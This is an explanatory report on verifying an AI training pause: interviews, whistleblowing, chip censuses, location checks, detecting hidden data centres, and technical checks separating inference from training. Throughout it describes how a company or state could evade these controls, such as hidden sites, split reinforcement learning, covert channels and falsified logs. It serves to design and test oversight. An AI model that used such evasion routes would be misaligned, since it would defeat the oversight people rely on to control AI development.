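Inspectors should choose whom they interview. They could use the staff directory and the scheduler's records to pick people who run large jobs, repair chips or pay for computing, and add a few people at random. They would interview each person separately and ask questions with definite answers, such as which runs the team stopped, on what day, and what it did with the chips afterwards. If the staff are telling the truth, their answers should roughly match one another and the logs. An invented story would be hard to keep consistent across dozens of details that the team could not prepare.

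OpenAI's agreement with Apollo departs from this in two ways. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR has proposed private interviews, which would be much more useful for checking a pause.

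Private interviews are harder to guarantee when the state itself wants to cheat. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. But an official in the room would also remind the researcher that the government could punish an answer it disliked. A recording that both governments could review later would offer some protection against misconduct, but it would not protect a frightened researcher. Inspectors should therefore treat a denial from someone under state pressure as weak evidence and rely more on the physical records.

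### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can report a secret project that inspectors would not know to ask about. Whistleblowers first need a secure channel to the verifier that accepts anonymous reports and that the employer does not control. The report should contain something inspectors can check, such as a date, a building or the name of a job. To protect the source, inspectors could request the relevant record along with many others, as if for a routine review. They would not accuse anyone until they had confirmed the claim from the company's own records.

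The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If n people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 100 people and a 2% chance each, this is 87%. With ten people it is only 18%, which is another reason automated research would be harder to detect. The formula overstates the protection if the employees all fear the same government, because then their decisions are not independent.

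Rewards can raise q. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers this a direct model. A voluntary pause couldn't fund rewards this way, because breaking it carries no penalty. For people in authoritarian states, Scher proposes asylum that extends to their families, since relatives left behind could suffer for the report.

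Employees also judge the risk of talking to an evaluator by what happens to their colleagues. OpenAI recently fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The firings could make other employees less willing to talk, though they are not proof of retaliation. A legal ban on retaliation would have to cover conversations with inspectors as well as formal complaints.

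### Code review

Code review could reveal a change in training methods without requiring an inspector to read everything a company writes. Scher proposes having an AI model screen the code of high-risk organisations. Combined with his suggestion of a signed record of all code, a review during a pause could work like this:

1. On the first day, the company records a hash of every program it uses for training, which fixes the starting version.
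2. It submits each later change to an AI reviewer that the verifier controls.
3. The reviewer compares the change with the starting version and reports only what matters for compliance, for example that the code contains a new training algorithm.
4. A human inspector examines the flagged code and asks its writer what it is for.
5. When a large job starts, the scheduler checks that the hash of its code matches a version the reviewer has approved.

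Without the last step, a company could submit harmless code and run something else. The inspector also has to trust the scheduler, which the company operates, so someone must occasionally check the machines directly. The AI reviewer needs to be good at recognising research and hard to deceive. Programmers already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws, but those tools are designed for programmers who want the flaws found. Code review is therefore promising for organisations that mostly intend to comply, but weaker against a company or state determined to cheat.

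### Work that moves elsewhere

A company under inspection could move its forbidden work to a rented data centre, a subsidiary or a government laboratory. Inspectors might notice people missing from meetings, a sudden drop in a team's code changes or unexplained payments for computing. Scher adds that intelligence agencies could watch for chip rentals and unusual hiring. None of this would reliably reveal a project that a state had always kept separate from its known companies.

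Reviewing large training runs could limit what a secret research project achieves. Researchers with a small secret group of chips might discover a better algorithm and then want to use it in a large data centre that inspectors monitor. The training code they submitted for review would contain the new method. Scher considers this check especially valuable, although it cannot catch anyone whose secret data centre is large enough for the final run.

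Inspectors need a right of entry to search an undeclared site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member state to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No state has used this right. Inspectors looking for secret AI work would also need to know which building to inspect, and a discrepancy in chip counts could give them a place to start.

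## Counting and locating the chips

To notice that chips are missing, a verifier must know how many exist, and nobody has a complete list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, uses counts by Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that companies had made 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

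Even if we know who owns a chip, we may not know which building it is in. The sites in Epoch's public catalogue of data centres hold only 15% of the chips. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with legal powers should do much better.

### Taking a census

A census would start with a small number of companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A verifier could combine their records with inspections as follows:

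1. TSMC and other manufacturers report how many chips of each model they have made. The memory firms report their own output separately, so the verifier can compare the two. If a chip carries eight stacks of memory, for example, 8 million stacks are enough for 1 million chips.
2. Nvidia and other chip designers hand over their sales records, with each chip's serial number and first buyer.
3. Each government declares the data centres on its territory and the number and model of chips in each.
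4. Inspectors visit the declared sites and count the chips.
5. At each site they check a random sample of serial numbers against the sales records.
6. From then on, owners report every sale, move, repair and disposal to a register. Buyer and seller report separately, so that a false entry needs two liars.
7. The verifier regularly compares the totals.

Sales records are weakest after the first sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually use a shell company to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

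Smugglers can change a chip's label, so inspectors should also have the chip sign a message with the secret cryptographic key that modern AI chips hold. This signature proves the chip's identity much more reliably than a label. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing or fake, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have to visit at short notice and count nearby sites on the same day so that an owner couldn't show them the same chips twice.

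The final comparison is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips confirmed destroyed.

Suppose the records show that a designer sold 1,000,000 chips. Inspectors find 930,000 at declared sites and 15,000 in warehouses, and they confirm that owners destroyed 25,000. The other 30,000, 3% of the total, could perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in a little over three months at the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier. A census therefore has to account for nearly every chip. The public count is far from that, with 22% not traced to a company.

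Nuclear inspectors balance stocks of uranium and plutonium in much the same way. Chips are easier to count because they come in whole units, but they aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to find.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between inspections, a verifier could check remotely that a chip has not moved. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

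greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 750 km. The real distance is probably below 500 km, because signals travel about a third more slowly in optical fibre. The chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away, because a signal would need more than 12 milliseconds to go there and back.

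A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, as long as the chip's key is still secret. Someone who had copied the key could answer from a permitted place while the chip was elsewhere. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, and justifies only a site visit, because network congestion can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, compared several ways of locating chips and judged this method the most promising. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has since found that such checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and recommends combining them with a small number of inspections. The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*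 (2026), because an unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond shifts the distance limit by about 30 km. This is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. The method also doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, which The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes as optional software that works out a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the program compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the program already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites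 after delivery.

If Nvidia's figure is comparable with Epoch's, the program covers about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nobody outside Nvidia has checked the figure. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. According to Nvidia, the signed replies work only on its two newest generations of chips, although Transformer reports a successful demonstration on the older H100.

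The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

By early December the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who say the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

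The Act requires less than its reputation suggests. The Commerce Department could choose among signal checks, inspections and company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that a company could move chips before a predictable visit. This is a sound criticism of any inspection scheme.

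In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, disagreed in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes the industry's objection hard to defend for the newest chips.

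A pause would need to cover many more chips than the Act does. The Act covers only exported chips, so it would not count those in American data centres, where OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their training, or those that China makes for itself. The results would also go to American officials, and China would be unlikely to accept their word on whether American companies had stopped.

### How many chips are already missing

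*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, gives an earlier estimate of 140,000 for 2024. If both are right, smuggling more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Both figures are uncertain because smugglers hide their sales.

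Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Nvidia told reporters the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". That figure includes only what prosecutors discovered, so it is weak evidence about the total. The estimate of 450,000 would be about 2% of the chips in Epoch's count. If those chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, in about a month they could match the largest training run that has a published compute estimate. They are probably spread among many buyers, however.

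Direct evidence of where smuggled chips end up is scarce. In October the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips through monitoring tools that operators had left open to the internet at addresses apparently in China. Of these, 374 were from the advanced Blackwell generation. Lava warned that the chips could be elsewhere, because operators can route traffic through another country. It also said it had not established any export violation.

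Many smuggled chips may be in data centres that a verifier already knows about, and some legally sold chips may be missing from every list. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips worldwide to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre, though a single owner is unlikely to hold all of those chips.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

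Large groups of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. In March 2025, Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, ran 200,000 chips on about 300 megawatts (MW):

300,000 kW ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip.

An undeclared site with 100,000 similar chips would need about 150 MW, including power for cooling and other equipment. That is roughly what 120,000 American homes use. Unlike most buildings, the site would use almost as much power at night as during the day. An electricity company would notice such a customer, and the builders would have to buy transformers and cooling equipment that a verifier could trace through sales records and permits.

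Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from space. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so the combination looks odd. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs fade as sites get smaller:

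| Chips at the site | Power at 1.5 kW each | Visible cooling | Others with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 150 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses |

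The assumption of about 1 kW per chip makes the power figures a third lower but doesn't change the pattern. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the same computing capacity will draw less power and become harder to spot.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested how well software could recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to set a firm limit, and an intelligence agency with better images could probably detect more.

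A state can hide larger sites if it tries to, for example by generating its own electricity so that nothing appears in a utility's records. Verifiers would therefore combine methods. If satellite analysis has a 40% chance of missing a site, power records have a 50% chance, and the two are independent, both will miss it 20% of the time. They would not be independent if the same government were disguising the building and falsifying the records.

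A tip about a chip shipment could lead inspectors to a building too small for satellites to pick out. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report smuggling 10–30% of the resulting fines. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that the bill would also require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House of Representatives still had to approve the bill.

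### The size at which enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three sub-problems. An authority must prevent rule-breaking on the chips it monitors, monitor all new chips, and find existing chips that remain unmonitored. They then ask how small a forbidden project can be before each of these measures stops working.

Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones become more expensive as the limit falls, but both still work because the authority follows each chip individually. As a last resort, it could cut the power to a data centre or halt chip production. It has no such fallback when searching for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if they are not deliberately concealed, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

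They compared eight published proposals and found that most concentrate on the chips an authority already knows about. Seven would keep a register of chip locations and six would use satellites. Two, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, list no method of finding hidden sites. Four of the eight propose a limit on training compute. The table converts those limits, and California's threshold for comparison, into the number of chips needed to reach them in 100 days:

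| Limit | Proposed by | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 290,000 | 430 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | California (duties only) | 29,000 | 43 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 4.3 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.4 MW |

A verifier could probably find a site large enough to break the highest limit. A site that broke either of the two lowest limits would be too small to find reliably from outside, so those limits depend on a nearly complete census of chips. Even 10,000 chips would pass California's threshold if they ran for a year instead of 100 days. Better algorithms could also shrink dangerous training runs below the smallest size a verifier can detect.

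Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the estimate of 10,000 chips is based largely on Clymer's test. In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a summary of the paper, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as forbidden runs need more than 10,000 chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues are similarly optimistic about large sites. They think that with a serious effort, governments could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years.

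### Training across many sites

A developer could also divide a run among several sites. Companies already do this openly with large data centres. Google, for example, reported in 2023 that it had trained its model Gemini Ultra across more than one. Splitting a run between two or three big sites would not hide it, because each would still need tens of megawatts.

Thousands of small sites would be much harder to see, but also much less efficient, because machines training one model must keep exchanging updates, and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is roughly 8,000 times less than the largest run with a published estimate. The result is two years old and came from a small company, so a state could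 certainly do better today, but it would need an enormous improvement to reach the frontier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that such a network could stay secret. The draft agreement by its researcher Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, so a violator would need at least 6,250 sites to keep 100,000 of them unmonitored. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* predicts tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one for installation and repairs. If each of 1,000 technicians independently had only a 0.5% chance of reporting the project, the probability of at least one report would be above 99%.

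A moderate number of medium-sized sites may be the greater danger. Twenty sites with 1,000 chips each would look no more suspicious than twenty hospitals, and a few hundred people could run them. They would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months if the connections between sites didn't slow training, though in practice they would. Satellites and power records would probably miss all the sites. The verifier's best chance of finding them would be to notice that 20,000 chips had disappeared from the register and trace their last owners.

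## Checking that known data centres are not training

A training pause would leave most data centres running existing models, so a verifier that has found a data centre still has to learn what its chips are doing. Inference verification means using technical checks to establish that a data centre said to be running models is not training them.

### Why training and inference look alike

Training is hard to distinguish from inference because both use the same chips and consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise as training because so much of it is inference.

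Training differs most clearly from inference in how much the chips have to communicate. When many chips train one model, each works out from its share of the data how the weights should change. The chips then combine these proposed changes, called gradients. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, a full set of gradients is a terabyte. Inference mostly involves exchanging text. In 2025 Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month and had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. Spread evenly, that is about 6,000 tokens, or 25 kilobytes, a second for every 100 chips.

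Each training step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced, while a model in service answers every request with the same weights. The checks below rely on one or both of these differences, or on measuring how busy the chips are.

| Check | Evidence | Compared with | What a pass shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Power readings | Near-zero use | Almost no computation of any kind | Ends useful work too |
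| Bandwidth limits | Data rate at each rack | An agreed maximum | Chips cannot exchange full gradients often | Training that communicates little |
| Network taps | Hashes of all traffic | Data the company stored | The company's record is genuine | Says little about which program ran |
| Recomputation | Sampled requests and answers | A fresh run of the declared model | The declared model produced the answer | Unlogged work |
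| Compute accounting | Work, power or memory use | The chips' full capacity | Little capacity is left over | Errors in the estimate |
| Memory wipes | Replies to timed questions | Known random numbers | No half-trained model remains | Memory that is hard to overwrite |
| Secure chips | Signed reports from the chip | A list of approved programs | The chip loaded an approved program | A dishonest or faulty chip |
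| Training records | Data, code and saved weights | A repeat of part of the run | The run happened as declared | Runs without a record |

### Switching off and slowing down

During a pause a company would have less use for its largest training clusters, and the simplest check is to switch them off. If the meter at a site with 100,000 chips falls from 150 MW to 1 MW, fewer than 700 chips can be running, and the remaining power could be going to lighting and security systems. The verifier would also have to seal any generators and make sure nobody moved the chips. A company that preferred to use the site to serve customers would have a reason to accept the more complicated checks.

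If the site stays on, the verifier could limit how fast its chips communicate. AI chips stand in racks of very roughly 100 H100-equivalents. Each rack usually connects to two networks, a frontend that carries prompts and answers and a much faster backend that carries gradients. The company would remove the backend cables between racks, and a simple device would cap the rate on the frontend. The effect on a trillion-weight model would be large:

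| Rate per rack | Time to send one terabyte | Time to send 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes per second | 2.5 seconds | 42 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 317 years |

A frontier training run needs at least thousands of updates. Text services could run under either of the lower limits, but the tightest would allow few images and no video.

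However, developers can train with less communication if each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares compressed changes. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way, with updates compressed 146-fold and shared every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-weight model with 10-second steps, each rack would compute for 5 minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update at 10 megabytes per second. Training could continue, but it would take about ten times as long. The real slowdown could be much greater, because Covenant-72B used only 20 copies and a frontier data centre would need thousands. A bandwidth limit slows reinforcement learning less, and it barely slows a researcher who trains a separate small model on each rack.

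### Recording what crosses the boundary

A network tap copies traffic without interrupting it. On an optical cable, it can be as simple as a glass splitter that diverts some of the light. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the verification researcher Naci Cankaya considers taps most practical where a data centre connects to the outside world, and estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Taps between the chips could only sample the traffic, because there is so much of it, and would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5% of the price. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million at the boundary and $20–150 million inside. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt already uses similar devices to record trading traffic.

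The verifier should not read this traffic, which includes customers' conversations and perhaps the company's models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to hash everything that enters or leaves. A check would run as follows:

1. The tap copies the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The company stores the traffic, with a list that matches hashes to requests and files.
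3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random.
4. The company loads the matching data into a sealed computer system inside the data centre.
5. That system recalculates the hashes. If they differ, the company has changed or lost part of the record.

The tap has to cover every route out of the building. Information could also leave by radio or along power lines, or be hidden in the timing of messages and the labels that computers attach to them. A filter called an active warden can rewrite the labels and even out the timing. Researchers at Rice University have built a fast one, but they assume that everyone trusts whoever runs it. Cankaya thinks cutting hidden signals to below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

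### Recomputing a sample

Genuine traffic could still come from a forbidden program, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) has the sealed system rerun the sampled request. The company says which approved model produced the answer, the system gives that model the same prompt, and the two answers should match. An answer from a secretly updated model would not match, nor would a file of gradients labelled as an answer.

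The verifier needs to recompute surprisingly few jobs. If a share f of the logged jobs is forbidden training and the verifier checks n jobs at random, the chance of missing all of it is

(1 − f)^n.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Smaller violations need more checks:

| Jobs recomputed | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
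| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of jobs, so 300 checks work as well for 17 billion requests a day (Cankaya's figure for a fleet of 200,000 chips) as for a million. But a random sample of jobs would almost never include a large training run logged as one job among billions. The verifier should instead pick a random chip and a random moment and check what that chip was doing, so that f is a share of chip time.

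Suppose a company with 200,000 chips gives 1% of its chip time to a forbidden run and logs it as inference. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, those 2,000 chips would need 145 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. With 300 checks a day, the chance that the run would go undetected for a week is below one in a billion.

This assumes that each check gives a clear answer, but recomputation doesn't always produce identical results. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips add in different orders depending on their software and on how many requests they handle together. A tiny rounding difference can change one token in a model's answer, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

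One solution is to accept small differences and calculate how likely the declared model was to produce each token. The other is to reproduce the original calculation exactly. Cankaya argues that this requires the model's weights, the type of chip, the software version, the way the company spread the model over its chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and it can be logged as a single number. Companies can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. DeepSeek reports that this reduces its speed very little, and Thinking Machines puts the loss at about 5%.

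A commenter on Cankaya's overview objected that one unpredictable component anywhere would break exact replay, and that the cost would drive work onto unmonitored chips. The commenter later conceded the point for inference but not for training. A related objection is that a violator could hide among false alarms. If 1% of honest jobs failed the check, 30,000 checks over 100 days would produce about 300 false alarms. A violator running 1% of the checked jobs would raise the total to about 600. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 50, so a verifier who knew the normal failure rate could easily tell that there was a violation. Proving it from any single job would be much harder, and the company could dispute each one.

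A match shows only that the declared program ran, so someone also has to decide whether that program is training. For ordinary services, it is enough to check the program against a list of approved models and code. A more general rule would require every permitted job to be reproducible from the approved weights, a few megabytes of input and a limited amount of computation. Text fits within the input limit, since a million tokens take up only about 2 megabytes. Training does not, because each step builds on earlier ones, and a single step on a very large model starts from 10 to 20 terabytes of changed weights and related data. The rule would still let a company use an approved model to write training material for another model.

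### Computation that nobody logged

Sampling fails completely if the company leaves the forbidden run out of the log. The share of forbidden jobs in the log is then zero, and (1 − 0)^n equals 1 for any number of checks. The taps might also record nothing unusual until someone moved the finished model out of the building. The verifier must therefore show that the logged jobs account for nearly everything the chips could have done. For a company with 200,000 chips, the remaining capacity matters as follows:

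| Capacity accounted for | Chips unexplained | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40,000 | 72 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 145 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 289 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 1,447 |

The verifier could first rerun the sampled jobs to measure how much computation each needed, then multiply the average by the number of jobs to estimate the site's total. Power meters give a separate estimate, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones. Both estimates are imprecise. Chips that generate answers spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so even an accurate log may account for only part of their theoretical capacity.

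Proof of work would use up the chips' remaining computing time. The verifier gives them a calculation large enough to fill that time, with a result that is easy to check but hard to produce without doing the calculation. This wastes electricity. Proof of memory uses less power. The verifier fills the unused memory with random numbers and asks for some of them at unpredictable moments. This is a good obstacle to training, which needs memory for gradients and other working data as well as the weights. Both methods require the verifier to know how many chips there are and how fast they run, so they depend on the chip census.

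### Wiping the memory

A memory wipe applies the same idea to everything a machine stores. The machine overwrites its memory with random-looking numbers, which erases any half-trained model stored there. It then answers queries about the numbers and reloads the approved model.

The hard part is proving that the machine stored the numbers. *Memory Wipes*, by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a method based on timing. The verifier sends a short starting value, from which the machine calculates a long chain of hashes that fills its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. In that time, the main processor in Amodo's test machine could calculate about 40,900 hashes. Recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536, so a correct reply within the time limit means that the value was in memory.

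Amodo tested a basic memory wipe on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Using speeds measured on a server with Nvidia's H200 chips, it estimated that wiping the working memory of a unit of a newer system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes. Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo's test drive averaged about 160 megabytes per second, so 15 terabytes would take more than 24 hours. Companies could avoid most of that delay by keeping disks outside the racks. Nobody has yet wiped a full GB200, and network switches also have their own memory.

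### How strict the checks must be

The hardest case combines a monitored site with a secret one. Suppose a developer has 95% of its chips in monitored data centres and 5% hidden elsewhere. It could divide reinforcement learning between them, so that the monitored chips produced the attempts and the hidden chips updated the weights. The monitored chips would be doing inference, as declared, but with an undeclared model. Any one of three measures would probably make this impractical with today's algorithms:

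- Accounting for more than 95% of the computation. The unexplained work would then be no greater than what the hidden site could do by itself.
- Wiping memory every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, even a 3-gigabyte piece of an updated model would take more than eight hours to reach a monitored rack, so a wipe would erase it long before it was complete.
- Reducing the hidden capacity of outgoing traffic to below 0.01%. Fewer than one in 10,000 attempts could then reach the hidden site. In published experiments, reinforcement learning began to suffer when researchers discarded 15 of every 16 attempts.

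These thresholds are rough estimates from 2026, and no public prototype had reached any of them at the time. Amodo's wipe took 43 minutes, about ten times too long, even without disks. Recomputation may be closer to its threshold. Prototypes seemed to leave about 1% of output unexplained, but that figure is for individual tokens. An undeclared model would get far more than 1% of the tokens in an answer wrong, so checking whole answers should leave much less room to hide data.

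All three thresholds also assume that training keeps needing much more communication than inference. Developers might take a year to find training algorithms that need less. If AI models were already doing most of the research, it could take far less time, and the checks might then fail without anyone breaking into them.

### Chips that report on themselves

Chips could supply much of this evidence directly. Many already have secure boot, which lets them start only with software that carries an approved signature. A chip can also use its secret key to sign a statement of which program it has loaded, which the verifier can check against a list of approved programs. If these statements can be trusted, they give a more detailed picture of what the chip is running than any outside device could.

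A rival state may not trust the chip's reports. The chip's manufacturer or government could have built in a backdoor, a hidden way to make the chip sign false statements. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors is enough to create one without adding any parts, and the change is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Taking a few chips apart would therefore not prove that the rest have no backdoor. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He recommends giving up on building AI chips that two rivals would both trust. Signed reports from chips could still be useful within one country, where the government may be willing to rely on the manufacturer.

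### Replaying permitted training

A pause would probably allow some training, such as small runs and fixes to models already in use, and the verifier would need to confirm that this training stayed within its limits. The main idea comes from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind model), which started much of this field. The paper proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, in a form that reveals nothing by itself, and that the developer keep a full record of each run, including the data, the code and regular copies of the weights.

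An inspector later picks a snapshot and asks which run it came from. The inspector then repeats the training from the last saved copy before the snapshot and checks that the result matches. If it does, the snapshot belongs to a declared run, and the inspector can add up how much compute that run used. A snapshot that fits no record is evidence of a forbidden run. In 2023 experiments on two language models, checking such records could take as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, because inspectors would have no snapshots from chips they didn't know about.

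Rounding causes trouble here too, because a small rounding difference in an early step grows in later ones. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* presents a way to keep the results the same on different types of chip. An auditor repeats the whole run, and if the final weights differ, the two sides compare their saved weights at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where the difference arose, and so on. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons identify the step in dispute. Repeating the run doubles the computation, so the method is better suited to the small runs that a pause would permit than to large ones.

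### Checking without revealing secrets

Recomputation puts the company's model, its customers' prompts and the verifier's software in one place. The verifier's machine could be designed to steal what it reads, while the company's could be designed to approve everything. Cankaya proposes using at least three machines, one trusted by the company, one by the verifier and one by a third party, all inside the data centre and cut off from outside networks. The machines run the same check and release a result only if they all agree. Splitters in the optical cable let each side see every bit that the other receives. If nothing is wrong, the output can be as short as a list of the hashes checked.

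Some information might still escape, but the model's weights would be much safer than the ideas behind them. At a leak of one kilobit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, while a description of a new algorithm could fit in a few kilobytes and leak in under a minute.

A zero-knowledge proof could keep the company's secrets off the verifier's machine altogether, because it proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it. These proofs could be fast enough for a verifier who samples, though people who work on AI verification usually dismiss them as too slow. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, three chips could produce about 320 proofs a day, enough to catch a 1% share with 95% probability. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times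 larger would need ten times as many chips, still a negligible part of a fleet of 200,000. Long conversations would take more computation to prove.

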